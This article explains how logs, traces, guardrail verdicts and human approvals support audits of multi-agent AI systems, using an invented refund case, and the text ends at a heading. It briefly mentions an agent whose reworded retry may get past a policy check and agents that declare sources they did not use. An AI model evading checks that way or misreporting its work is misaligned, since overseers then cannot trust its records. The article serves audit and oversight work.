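# What Logs, Traces, Guardrail Outputs and Human Reviews Establish About Multi-Agent AI Systems

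## Multi-agent systems and the records they leave

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that pass work to one another to complete a task. Each agent combines a large language model, which takes in text and generates more text, with instructions and tools, such as a search engine, a customer database or a payment service. The model processes its input, calls a tool or writes an answer, then processes whatever comes back, and repeats this loop until it finishes.

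Usually one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task and delegates parts of it to the others. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that answers research questions this way. A lead agent reads the question, makes a plan and starts several subagents, which search in parallel and report back. The lead agent decides whether more searching is needed, and at the end a separate agent adds the citations. On Anthropic's internal research test, a system with its Claude Opus 4 model as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 models as subagents outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) as ordinary chats. By late 2026 coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor supported the same pattern, according to *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark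 of how well agents delegate.

### Tool calls and handoffs

A tool call is an agent's request to outside software. The model cannot open a database or move money by itself, so it writes the name of a tool and the arguments for it, such as an order number. The software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. OpenAI's *Tracing*, a guide for developers who build agents on that company's platform, describes this cycle of request, result and new response. Because the request passes through ordinary software, a developer can record outside the model what the agent requested and what it received.

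A handoff is the message and context that one agent passes to another when it delegates work or returns it. Some developers use the word more narrowly. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses it only when a specialist agent takes over the conversation, and uses "agents as tools" for cases where a manager agent calls specialists and keeps control of the reply. The broader definition given here covers both.

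Handoffs matter so much because a subagent usually starts with very little information and may have no way of knowing what the orchestrator left out. *MS-Eval* describes a pattern in which each subagent has its own context window (the text a model can read at one time), its own instructions and a short list of permitted tools. Anthropic's engineers found that a subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. When their lead agent wrote only a brief instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

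*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can build working agents, measured how often such omissions occur. Its orchestrator passed coding work to a subagent that saw only what the orchestrator wrote into each call. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator never passed on a detail that it had and the subagent needed. The true figure is probably higher, because a detail that arrived after the subagent had written the code was counted as the subagent's error. The omissions were concentrated in compliance-review tasks, where the affected builds scored 0.18 on average and the rest scored 0.44, though this comparison cannot show that the missing details caused the whole gap. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studied the handoff of rules that an agent had worked out for itself and found a loss in all six models it measured.

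A handoff can also keep a fact but change what it means for the next agent. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial office tasks in which a reviewing agent first correctly spots an obstacle, such as a missing security approval for sending a document outside the company. A handoff then carries that finding to an executing agent, which cannot see the original policy. In one illustration, the handoff still mentions the approval but calls it a formality. When the handoff stated the obstacle in full, no executing agent took the forbidden action. When the finding passed through a simulated chain of summaries, 97.2% of the handoffs lost or weakened the requirement, but only 31.9% of the episodes ended in the forbidden action. In at least 65% of the episodes, then, a faulty handoff came before an acceptable final action, and checking only outcomes would have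 missed the fault.

### Four kinds of evidence

A run is one execution of the system on one task, from request to outcome, and a step is any action within it by an agent, a check or a person. The final answer often shows little about what went wrong during the run. Users of Anthropic's research product complained that agents were "not finding obvious information", and the engineers could not tell whether the agents had searched badly, chosen poor sources or run into broken tools. They could diagnose the failures only after adding full tracing to the live system.

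The oldest kind of record is the log, a time-stamped list of events. A program writes log entries only where a developer has added code to do so. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, the project behind a common open standard for such records, warns that log entries usually lack context, such as where in the program a call came from.

A trace supplies some of that context. It links the records of one run, called spans, each of which covers a single operation, and shows which step started which. Tracing software produces the trace while the agents work or assembles it afterwards. OpenAI's platform records traces by default. In a real example from OpenAI, a main agent and two subagents produced 11 model responses and 10 tool calls in 97 seconds. The trace places each response and call under the agent that made it. The two subagents worked at the same time, so a chronological list would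 have mixed their entries.

Guardrails leave a different kind of record, a verdict. A guardrail is an automatic check that allows, blocks or escalates an input, an output or a tool call. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Aegis, which inspects each tool call before the tool runs and returns "allow", "block" or "pending". A "pending" verdict holds the call for a person. The check may be a fixed rule or a second model. In a sample from OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a small agent decides whether a customer is asking for help with maths homework. In OpenAI's developer kit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, output guardrails only for the agent that writes the final output, and tool guardrails only on the tools a developer has attached them to, so a message from an orchestrator to a subagent in the middle of a run may go unchecked.

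Human review is a person's inspection of an action or of a finished run, including approval before an action goes ahead. *Measuring Agents in Production*, a study based on 20 case studies and a survey of 86 practitioners with deployed systems, found that 74% of production agents depend mainly on human evaluation and that 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. The person makes the decision, but software usually writes the record of it, so the record may not match what the person decided. OpenAI describes approval as a pause in which "a person or policy" accepts or rejects the action, and the sample code in its guide approves every pending request in a loop. This is harmless in a demonstration, but in a live system the same code would record approvals that no person had given.

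### Who or what wrote the record

The name of a record (log, trace, verdict, approval) does not settle how much weight it can bear. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, sort records by how they came to exist. The software around the agents writes instrumented records as events occur: this agent called this tool with these arguments. Inferred records come from a model or a person who judges the run afterwards, for instance an analyst who concludes that a particular message led to a wrong payment. Declared records are the agent's own reports, such as a source it cites or a statement that it has checked an order. (The survey has a fourth value, derived, for links that someone computes from existing records without observing anything new.)

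Wang and colleagues rank declared records as the weakest, because an agent may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored note it never mentions. The researchers put an agent's written reasoning in the same class, since it is text the model produced, not an observation of the computation behind the answer. Claims about responsibility count as inferred, however confidently they are worded.

A single log entry often mixes these origins. Suppose an agent reports in a logged message that a customer's order came to $60. The fact that the agent sent this message at that time is instrumented, but the $60 total is declared, however carefully the software stored the message. Guardrail verdicts and approvals are mixed in the same way. Software can record exactly when a check returned "allow", but whether the action was acceptable remains a judgement from a rule, model or person.

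### Four kinds of conclusion

Nian and colleagues imagine a company whose agent emailed a customer's information to someone who should not have received it. The next day, an auditor asks what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. In practice, people also often ask what caused the failure and whether the system is safe to keep running. Checking compliance mostly means comparing what happened with a rule, which leaves four kinds of conclusion: what happened, what caused it, who or what was responsible, and whether the system is safe to keep running.

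Conclusions about what happened require the least inference from the record, but even these can fail when a detail is missing. If a log shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data returned, an auditor can tell that the call took place but not what information the agent obtained.

Conclusions about cause depend on what would have happened otherwise. If a message caused a payment, the payment would have been different without the message. Wang and colleagues point out that a log can record that a subagent produced a message, but not that the outcome would have changed without it. A tool's output can also influence a decision without justifying it.

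Responsibility depends on duties as well as causes, including who had the job of checking, who had the authority to stop the action, and who set the system up. The people and programs involved may form a long chain. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which uses a third party's add-on. The add-on calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. If the log contains only the second agent's call, the auditor can see who acted last but not who started the task.

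A conclusion about general safety covers runs that have not happened yet. Anthropic notes that agents vary from run to run even when they start from identical instructions, so a clean record of one run is weak evidence about the next thousand. A single failure proves that the failure is possible but gives almost no idea of how often to expect it.

### The refund case

In this invented example, a company uses a multi-agent system to pay refunds. An orchestrator receives each request and delegates to a records agent, which looks up orders, and a payments agent, which prepares payments. A guardrail checks the payee and the policy wording of every payment, but not the amount. A person must check the amount of any refund above $500 before the money goes out.

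1. The orchestrator asks the records agent for the customer's order.
2. The records agent returns a figure of $480.
3. The orchestrator writes a handoff to the payments agent that gives the amount as $4,800.
4. The payments agent prepares a payment of $4,800.
5. The guardrail allows it.
6. The reviewer approves it after six seconds.
7. The system sends the money.

At $480 the refund would have gone out without any reviewer. The larger figure is what brought a person into the run.

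Suppose the company keeps a log of all seven steps, and the figures $480 and $4,800 appear in it one step apart. Those entries may contain what the order database returned, or only what two agents wrote about it.

The trace links the orchestrator's handoff to the payments agent's work, and the wrong amount first appears in that handoff. An auditor would still need to determine whether the payment would have been correct if the handoff had said $480, and how much to trust any explanation the orchestrator wrote for the larger figure.

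The guardrail also returned "allow" for an actual payment. What does that verdict establish about a refund whose amount is wrong, and what would a thousand such verdicts establish about the system?

The approval includes a name and a time. Did the reviewer check the amount in those six seconds? If not, is the reviewer responsible, or the orchestrator's developers, or whoever decided that this was enough of a safeguard?

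## Stating the claim and the evidence that would decide it

An auditor cannot answer "did the agents behave?" from any log of the refund run, because the question doesn't specify which rule the agents should have followed or which actions count. Before anyone opens the record, Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, asks for the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain those records. The claim "our agent is safe" specifies none of these things. Zhao borrows this approach from ordinary assurance work, where practitioners check that suitable criteria and obtainable evidence exist before accepting a job.

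The refund company could restate its question as the claim that "every refund above $500 that the payments agent sent in March had a reviewer's approval, for that payee and amount, before the money went out, as version 3 of the refund policy requires." Comparing the payment provider's list of transfers with the approval service's list of decisions would settle it. This claim is much narrower than the original question and doesn't cover whether the amounts were right. The company needs another claim for that, such as "every refund matched the order total in the database", and the database's records to check it.

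### Three verdicts

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim like this. The records contradict the claim if they establish that even one refund broke the rule. They support it if they show that the list of refunds is complete and that every refund on it complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. For example, the claim is undecidable if all thousand refunds on the list complied but the auditor cannot rule out another that never reached it.

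Zhao uses the example of an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm's policy requires a person to grant permission beforehand for each external email with an attachment, naming the recipient and the file. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation under the user's name, but the server that issues permissions had no matching grant. If the server's log is complete, that one email is enough to contradict the firm's claim. For another email, the firm had lost the server's log for the relevant hour. The person may have granted permission during that hour, so the lack of a surviving record doesn't establish a violation. The firm's settings included an approval step, which shows how someone configured the agent but not what it sent in March.

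Auditors need to report undecidable verdicts separately from passes. *Operational Identity* (2026), a paper on auditing rules of sameness, treats an undecided case the same as one that nobody has examined. Privacy limits and trade secrets often produce such cases. If auditors counted them as passes, a system that no outsider could inspect would look compliant.

### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues start from the other end and ask what a system must have recorded before an auditor can defend any verdict. They write the verdict as

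V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action, c its context, ν ("nu") either "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy, r the component or chain of components responsible, and σ ("sigma") the protection of the record against later changes. Each part depends on a separate condition, and each condition has two measures.

| Condition | Part of the verdict | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
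| Action recoverability | s | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all | Share of the necessary details that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | c | Share of the run's phases that the record shows | Number of steps, or length of time, in the phases it does not show |
| Policy checkability | ν | Share of stated policies that the record can decide | Time from a violation to the point where the record is enough to establish it |
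| Responsibility attribution | r | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started the task | Average length of the chain an auditor can recover |
| Evidence integrity | σ | Level of protection, from none to digital signatures | Time it takes to verify that protection |

A log can score well on one measure in a pair and badly on the other. Suppose the refund log has an entry for each of the seven steps, but the payment entry gives only the tool's name and the time. The first measure of action recoverability is 100% because every action appears, but an auditor who needs the payee, amount, order number and time of the payment would find only the time.

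Lifecycle coverage concerns phases such as retries, approvals and handoffs. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewords it and tries again, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only a database query and a sent email, an auditor cannot tell whether the email passed on the first attempt or a retry got around the policy.

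The list of five comes from the form of the verdict, so it is only as complete as that form. Nian and colleagues do not formally prove that nothing is missing. They also let each company set its own minimum scores, without guidance on suitable values. One of their conventions oddly gives a company with no stated policies a perfect score on the first measure of policy checkability, because none of its policies is undecidable.

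### Why one missing field can block a whole class of policies

The framework's main formal result concerns policy checkability. Let π be a policy, F the set of fields needed to decide it, and L the audit record. Let S be the steps whose entries could help, which for the refund rule are the payment and the approval. The proposition is:

If some field f in F is missing from the recorded fields of every step in S, then π(L) = ⊥.

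The symbol ⊥ means "undecidable from the record". If checking a policy requires a detail that the log never captures, nobody can check the policy from that log, however many events it contains.

Nian and colleagues define a policy as decidable only if the recorded fields, pooled across all the relevant steps, include everything in F. If the pool lacks f, it does not include all of F, so the policy is undecidable. They acknowledge that this is "not a deep result", and the proof does little more than restate the definition.

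A lemma in Zhao gives a better reason. In one version of the refund run, the reviewer approves at 14:02 and the money leaves at 14:03. In another, the money leaves at 14:03 and the reviewer approves at 14:05. If the log does not record when approvals happen, both versions leave the same record, though only the first complied. Any method that works from the record alone must give both the same verdict, so "comply" or "violate" would be wrong for one of them. The log's format is usually the same for every run, so the missing time also makes it impossible to check any other rule about the order of approval and action, such as "approve before emailing a customer" or "approve before deleting a file".

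The proposition is too strict if F is a fixed list, because a missing field prevents a verdict only when the known facts don't settle the answer. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, had already treated each fact in an incomplete log as true, false or unknown. Their algorithm checks as much of a policy as the log allows and returns the rest, which an auditor can check when more information arrives. The refund rule is satisfied if the refund is $500 or less or if someone approved it beforehand, so a recorded refund of $480 satisfies it even if the log has no field for approvals.

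The proposition also misses some gaps. Because it pools fields across steps, it can detect a detail that the log never records, but not one that is missing from a single entry. If the log gives the time of every approval except one, the proposition does not apply, yet the claim may still be undecidable for the refund whose approval has no recorded time.

### Two claims about the same approval

The amount, the approval event and the times of the approval and payment are enough to decide whether a run complied with the rule "A refund above $500 needs prior approval." In the refund case, a named reviewer approved the payment and the system then sent $4,800. The run complied with the rule, but the customer received ten times the order amount in the records agent's output.

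An auditor should check that the approval entry includes the payee and the amount before accepting that verdict. The reviewer's name and the time show only that the reviewer approved something. If an agent could change the payment after approval, the reviewer might have approved a different sum from the one paid.

Deciding whether "the approver saw the order amount" requires another field that records what was on the screen. Logging standards may not require that field. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a requirement from OWASP, a software-security organisation, that audit logs include "approver identity, timestamp, action parameters, and decision outcomes". A log that fully met this requirement would contain the $4,800, which is a parameter of the payment. It would not show whether the $480 order amount appeared on the approver's screen, so the claim would be undecidable.

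The company could fix this by saving with each approval a copy of what the screen displayed. The auditor could then tell whether the screen showed the order amount, but not whether the reviewer read it. According to Zhao, an auditor cannot determine what an approver understood, even with complete records.

### What caused the payment and what justified it

An explanation of why the payment was $4,800 should also separate what influenced the output from what supports it, as Wang and colleagues do. To test for influence, an auditor removes or changes an item, reruns the step and checks whether the behaviour changes. To test for support, someone reads the evidence and the claim and judges whether the evidence, if true, justifies the claim to a standard fixed in advance. The support test does not depend on what the agent did, so a document can support an agent's claim even if the agent never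 opened it.

Suppose the refund system stores notes from earlier conversations, and one note wrongly records that this customer always buys in lots of ten. The orchestrator reads the note and multiplies $480 by ten. Without the note, the handoff would have listed $480, so the note caused the overpayment. But it did not justify the higher amount, because even an accurate note about the customer's habits would not show what this order cost. The log may show that the software gave the note to the orchestrator, but that alone does not establish that the note affected the amount or supported it.

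A false item can still pass the test for support, because the test takes the item's content as given. If the note had read "this order came to $4,800", it would have supported the payment even though the order database contradicts it. The auditor has to record separately that the database contradicts the note and that nobody may rely on the note from then on. An auditor who wants to know whether the payment was correct must therefore check the source as well as the support.

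### Judgement, intent and missing phases

Nian and colleagues limit their framework to rules that a program can check, such as "tool X requires prior user approval". They leave out rules that someone must interpret, such as "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer". Real rulebooks contain many such rules. Garg and colleagues studied the 84 clauses on sending health information in the privacy rule under HIPAA, a US health law. They estimated that a program could check every element of only 17 clauses, and at least 80% of the elements in another 24. One exception in the law depends on whether a hospital believes that a death was suspicious, which nobody can determine from a log of messages.

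Language models can now attempt some of these judgements. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested a method on 900 agent runs in which one model wrote a general account of each run and another checked new policies against that account alone. For policies in one benchmark that combined several facts, the method scored 0.777, while a larger model that read the full runs scored 0.713. The score is roughly the chance of ranking a violation above a compliant case, so guessing would give 0.5. The method may be good enough to choose which runs a person should read first, but it is much less reliable than a mechanical check.

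Intent is even harder to establish. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) considers rules that allow an action only for a certain purpose. Even if everything in the log fits the permitted purpose, someone with a different purpose might have acted the same way, and the paper calls proving compliance "practically impossible". In the refund case, a copying error and a deliberate overpayment could have produced the same handoff.

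The framework is also hard to apply when a phase leaves no entry. Its coverage measure counts the phases that took place, which an auditor with only the record may not know. For example, an unrecorded retry looks the same in the record as no retry. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase, but treat the problem as open.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents. When a model sends several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and saves neither the calls nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs in one set, yet all 19 records looked complete.

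### How good is the evidence for the framework?

Nian and colleagues rely on three of their own tools: a code scanner, the Aegis guardrail and a method for identifying which agent wrote which text when logs are missing. They acknowledge this as a limitation. Zhao's paper comes from an overlapping group, so its agreement with the framework is not independent support.

The scanner described in *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) checks code and configuration files for risky patterns without running the agents. It reported 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects and rated 269 of them critical. Of the 617 findings, 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues argue that a system with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy audit evidence.

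That is plausible, but the scan did not measure any of the five conditions. A tool that accepts unchecked input may still log every call in full. The findings are also warnings, and only 134 fell in the scanner's highest confidence tier. On a test set with 42 known flaws, the scanner found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. A later version did much worse on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, where automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw trusts its plugins by design. The six projects also do not represent deployed products very well, since they include a simulation of human behaviour and a research benchmark.

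Better support comes from groups with no authors in common. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 public sources on agent systems, including papers and technical documents. Monitoring traces were clearly described in 37 of them, but only 6 clearly described where a person or rule could stop an action, and only 4 made clear whether the check on the result was independent. Shi and DiFranzo chose sources with detailed technical information, so typical documentation is probably worse, though companies may have controls they do not describe in public. Dai and colleagues audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

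These studies are good evidence that records are often inadequate. They do not test whether the five conditions help auditors reach correct verdicts, and Nian and colleagues have not yet fully audited a deployed system. Zhao's method is also untested. Zhao proposes testing it by planting known violations in complete records, deleting some fields or whole logs, and counting how often the method gives the right verdict, which may be "undecidable".

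## Recording a run so that it can be reconstructed

A missing field can make a claim impossible to settle, so developers have to choose before the run what the software will record. Tracing software does most of this recording and gives each span identifiers that let an auditor reconstruct the run.

### Spans and identifiers

When a request arrives, the software generates a random trace identifier, which every span in the run shares. Each span also has its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. The software also records each span's start and end times and its attributes, which are named details such as an agent's version or the amount of a payment.

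The refund run might produce the spans below. The table omits the trace identifier, which is the same for every span, and some of the model calls.

| Span | Parent | Operation | Seconds from start | Useful attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | none | Orchestrator runs | 0.0–17.0 | Agent name and version |
| 02 | 01 | Records agent runs | 1.2–4.0 | Message received; reply of $480 |
| 03 | 02 | Tool call: look up the order | 2.0–2.3 | Order number; what the database returned |
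| 04 | 01 | Model call: orchestrator writes the handoff | 4.2–6.0 | Full input; output with $4,800 |
| 05 | 01 | Payments agent runs | 6.1–16.2 | Handoff received, with $4,800 |
| 06 | 05 | Model call: payments agent prepares the payment | 6.5–7.8 | Full input; payee and $4,800 |
| 07 | 05 | Guardrail check | 8.0–8.2 | Policy version; payment checked; "allow" |
| 08 | 05 | Human review | 8.5–14.5 | Reviewer; payee and amount; "approve" |
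| 09 | 05 | Tool call: send the payment | 14.8–15.6 | Payee; $4,800; provider's reply |

The parent column turns the list into a tree. The payment (09) belongs to the payments agent (05), which the orchestrator (01) started. But spans 04 and 05 have the same parent, so the tree alone doesn't show that the text written in span 04 became the input to span 05. An auditor has to compare the two recorded texts to establish that.

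Inside one program, the tracing library keeps the current span's identifier in memory. If the payments agent runs on another machine, the orchestrator's software must send the trace identifier and its own span identifier with the handoff. Engineers call this context propagation. The usual format, a web standard called W3C Trace Context, puts both identifiers in a request header, along with a flag showing whether the sender is recording the run. The receiving software then uses the sender's span as the parent of its own first span.

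The header is separate from the text that the model reads, so an agent that rewrites a handoff cannot garble the identifiers. The link breaks more easily when one agent leaves its work for the next in a file or a queue. Unless a developer has added code to save the identifiers there too, the next agent's software starts a new trace, and one run looks like two unrelated runs.

### What the OpenTelemetry conventions cover

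Two companies could record the same spans under different names. OpenTelemetry publishes "semantic conventions", which are standard names and definitions for fields, so that one company's tools can read another's traces. Older conventions covered web requests and database queries, but Greptime (2026), a database company, points out that they had nothing for invoking an agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* fills that gap with operations for creating an agent, invoking one and running a workflow. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls and tool calls. The main fields in the versions from spring 2026 were these:

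| Fields | When to record them | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Type of operation; model provider | Always | Development |
| Model requested; conversation identifier; agent name, identifier and version | When available or applicable | Development |
| Model that answered; token counts; tool-call identifier | Recommended | Development |
| Instructions; messages to and from the model; tool arguments and results | Only if the developer opts in | Development |
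| Type of error; server address and port | Recommended, or required in certain cases | Stable |

"Development" means the definitions may still change. The only stable fields are general ones that engineers also use for ordinary software, and are more useful for diagnosing an outage than for auditing a refund. The listed operations don't include a guardrail check or a human approval, so the refund company would have to invent its own names for spans 07 and 08.

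The definitions were still changing in 2026. According to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), a monthly bulletin from a monitoring company, version 1.41.0 required tool-call spans to include the tool's name. In June, version 1.42.0 moved all the generative AI conventions to a separate repository so that the responsible group could revise them outside the main release cycle. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found on 21 August that the new repository was still marked "Development" and had no official release. Datadog's summaries of later months, up to October, mention no stable release. In late November, the old page contained only a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, pointing to the new repository.

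These changes affect audits because old and new names coexist. OpenTelemetry tells developers of libraries that use version 1.36 or earlier to keep the old names by default until a user opts in to the new ones. Two agents in the same run may therefore use different names for the same thing, and a search for one name will miss spans that use the other. Datadog reported in May that OpenTelemetry had added a converter that translates two rival vocabularies into the official one. A talk at Observability Summit North America (2026) that month described adoption as uneven.

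The conventions leave out prompts and outputs by default and make tool arguments and results optional. With the default settings, the refund trace could contain all nine spans but neither the $480 nor the $4,800 figure. An auditor would learn that the payment tool ran for 0.8 seconds, but not how much it paid.

OpenTelemetry chose this default because the text can be large and sensitive. Developers can instead put the text on the spans, which suits test systems, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems with sensitive data or a lot of traffic, because the company can then restrict access to the text without restricting access to the trace. The spring 2026 version had no standard format for the references, so an outside auditor would need the company's help to follow them.

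### Full inputs or outputs only

Saving full inputs can be expensive because a model usually receives the whole conversation again at every call. Suppose each of n calls adds k tokens to the conversation. If the software saves the full input every time, it stores

k(1 + 2 + … + n) = kn(n + 1)/2 tokens.

If a log stores the full conversation at every call, 20 calls that each add 1,000 tokens produce 210,000 tokens of logs, although the conversation contains only 20,000. A company can avoid most of this duplication by storing each message once and recording, for every call, which messages the model received and in what order.

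Saving only outputs is simpler, but it leaves out the instructions, retrieved documents and stored notes that the agent received. In the refund case, the outputs would show $480 followed by $4,800, but not whether the orchestrator had received the false note about a customer who buys in lots of ten. Without the original input, nobody could rerun the step with the note removed. Missing inputs also make it harder to find the step that caused a failure.

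Even a company that saves inputs may not save them in full. OpenTelemetry allows libraries to shorten long messages, and storage services often limit the size of a field. If the software shortens a handoff message, it should record the original length and mark the cut. Otherwise an auditor may conclude that the orchestrator left out a detail that the tracing software removed.

### Sampling before or after the run

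Busy systems often keep only a sample of their traces. The cheapest method, head sampling, decides at the start of a run, before anyone can know how it will turn out. If the software keeps 1% of runs at random, the decision is independent of whether the run contains an incident, so

P(kept | incident) = P(kept and incident) / P(incident) = 0.01 × P(incident) / P(incident) = 0.01.

At a 1% sampling rate, a company that processes 100,000 refunds would keep about 1,000 traces, but the chance of keeping the trace of one particular $4,800 refund is only 1%. If the same fault occurs k times, the chance of keeping at least one example is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. The fault would have to occur 69 times for that chance to reach 50%.

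Separate sampling decisions make this much worse in a multi-agent system. If the orchestrator, the records agent and the payments agent each kept 1% of their spans independently, the chance of keeping all three parts of a given run would be one in a million (0.01³). The flag in the trace header prevents this if every agent's software follows the orchestrator's decision.

A company may also apply a low sampling rate to its agents without meaning to. Standard spans pass automatically through a company's existing sampling and redaction rules, which *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) lists as an advantage. If an engineer set a 1% rate for website page views years ago, that rate could also apply to payments by agents.

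Tail sampling means deciding whether to keep a run's record after the run has ended or a set time has passed. The company could keep every run with an error, a blocked action or a payment above $500, plus a random sample of the rest. This rule would keep the run with the $4,800 refund because of its amount, whereas a rule that kept only visible failures would have discarded it because every check passed.

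The drawback of tail sampling is that the software has to hold every span until it decides whether to keep the run. If a run waits an hour for a reviewer, the software may reach its time limit and decide before the approval or the payment has happened. Restarts also cause data loss. In May 2026, any change to the settings of OpenTelemetry's Collector, the program that receives and forwards spans, restarted all its parts, and Datadog noted that the tail sampler lost its accumulated information each time. OpenTelemetry has accepted a proposal to restart only the parts that a change affects.

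Companies can sample different kinds of data at different rates. The refund company could keep a short record of every payment and approval, which takes little space, and sample only the long texts. OpenTelemetry also advises running the code that sends texts to external storage whether or not the sampler keeps the span. That code should save the trace and span identifiers with each text, because if the span is discarded, its reference to the text is lost too.

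### Redaction and retention

Prompts and handoffs often contain names, addresses and account numbers. Removing these before the software stores anything protects customers best, but the evidence is permanently lost. If the developer instead replaces each account number with the same code wherever it appears, an auditor could still check that the handoff, the approval and the payment all had the same payee, without learning who it was.

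Redacting whole fields is easier to automate. A proposal that OpenTelemetry accepted in May 2026 would let each field's definition include a sensitivity category, which software could use to decide what to redact. But a handoff is usually a single text field that contains both the customer's name and the amount, so redacting the field to hide the name would also remove the $4,800. The company can avoid this by also recording the amount, currency and order number as separate attributes.

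Some products offer an all-or-nothing choice. Boyu Wang describes a setting in TrueFoundry, a product that routes requests to models, which removes inputs and outputs from exported traces but keeps token counts, timing and model names. The remaining data is enough to investigate costs and delays, but not the refund.

OpenTelemetry doesn't set a retention period either. The company has to consider how long it takes to discover its mistakes, alongside storage costs, privacy and any legal duty to keep logs. A customer who receives too little will probably complain within days, but one who receives ten times too much may say nothing. If the company deletes traces after 30 days, it will no longer have the evidence when its accountants discover the overpayment at the end of the quarter.

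The parts of a record should also expire together. Keeping a trace for a year is of limited use if the texts it refers to are deleted after a month. The same applies to old versions of the agents' instructions and the refund policy, since a version number in a span helps only if somebody can still find that version.

### Retries, blocked attempts and fallbacks

The record needs a separate span for each attempt at a request, with its own outcome, not just a span for the attempt that succeeded. If the first request to the payment provider times out and the payments agent sends it again, the provider may have processed both. The record therefore also needs the payment reference that the provider uses to recognise duplicates.

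If the tracing code starts a span only when a tool starts, a call that the guardrail blocked leaves no tool span. A reworded retry would then look like a first attempt, as in the email example from Nian and colleagues. The guardrail's software should therefore record both what it checked and its verdict, including when it blocks the call.

A fallback is a switch to a substitute, such as a second model when the first is unavailable. OpenTelemetry's conventions help identify fallbacks between models because they have separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that answered. The provider field is less reliable. OpenTelemetry warns that it may not match the actual provider, because several companies offer other companies' models through the same type of connection.

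### Branches, merged results and shared memory

Parallel work fits easily into a trace, because spans that overlap in time can have the same parent. Recording the step where an agent combines the results is harder, because a span can have only one parent. OpenTelemetry allows extra connections, called span links, from one span to others. Without them, the trace shows the combining step under the orchestrator but not which results went into it. Wang and colleagues represent a run as a graph instead of a tree, with a different type of connection for each kind of relation.

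Shared memory can make one agent depend on another without a direct call, because one writes a note that the other reads later, perhaps in a different run. The false note about lots of ten might have come from a conversation months before the refund, and nothing in the refund's own tree would lead back to it. To link the two, the software has to record every write and read with the note's identifier and version, and save the writer's trace identifier with the note. Boyu Wang reports that the new OpenTelemetry repository includes memory operations.

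Timestamps from different machines can also put events in the wrong order. In the table, the reviewer approves at 14.5 seconds and the payment starts at 14.8. If the approval service's clock is one second fast, it will record the approval at 15.5, and a refund that complied with the policy will look like a violation. The opposite error could make a violation look compliant. When two clocks may disagree by up to d seconds, their timestamps establish the order of two events only if the timestamps differ by more than d seconds.

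A dependency between two events can establish their order without accurate clocks. Suppose the approval service generates an unpredictable code when it approves a payment, and the payment request has to include that code. A request that contains the code must have come after the approval.

### Calls between companies

Many agents call tools or other agents that belong to other companies. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol for connecting AI applications to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for communication between agents on different companies' platforms. Beheshti, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* that the protocols do not by themselves define what it means to delegate a task or what would count as evidence of compliance.

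OpenTelemetry's conventions for MCP cover spans on both sides of a call and the identifiers that connect them. The conventions were also still in development in August 2026, and Boyu Wang cautions that not every MCP implementation follows them. A2A messages commonly travel as web requests, which can carry the same trace header, but the sender's software has to include the header and the receiver's software has to use it.

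Suppose the refund company hires an outside firm to run its payments agent. The trace may break because a security filter removes the header, or because the firm's software ignores it and starts a new trace. The firm may also have good reason not to use identifiers from outsiders, who could put anything in them. In that case, it could start its own trace and link it to the refund company's span.

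Even if the identifiers reach the firm, it will probably store its spans in its own system. The refund company would then have one span containing its request for $4,800 and the firm's reply, but no record of the guardrail check or the approval if those happened inside the firm. An auditor would need the firm's records, so the contract should specify which spans the firm will keep, for how long, and who may ask for them. The refund company should also save the firm's reference for the task, which may be the only way to match the two sets of records if the trace identifier is lost.

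### What a sound trace establishes

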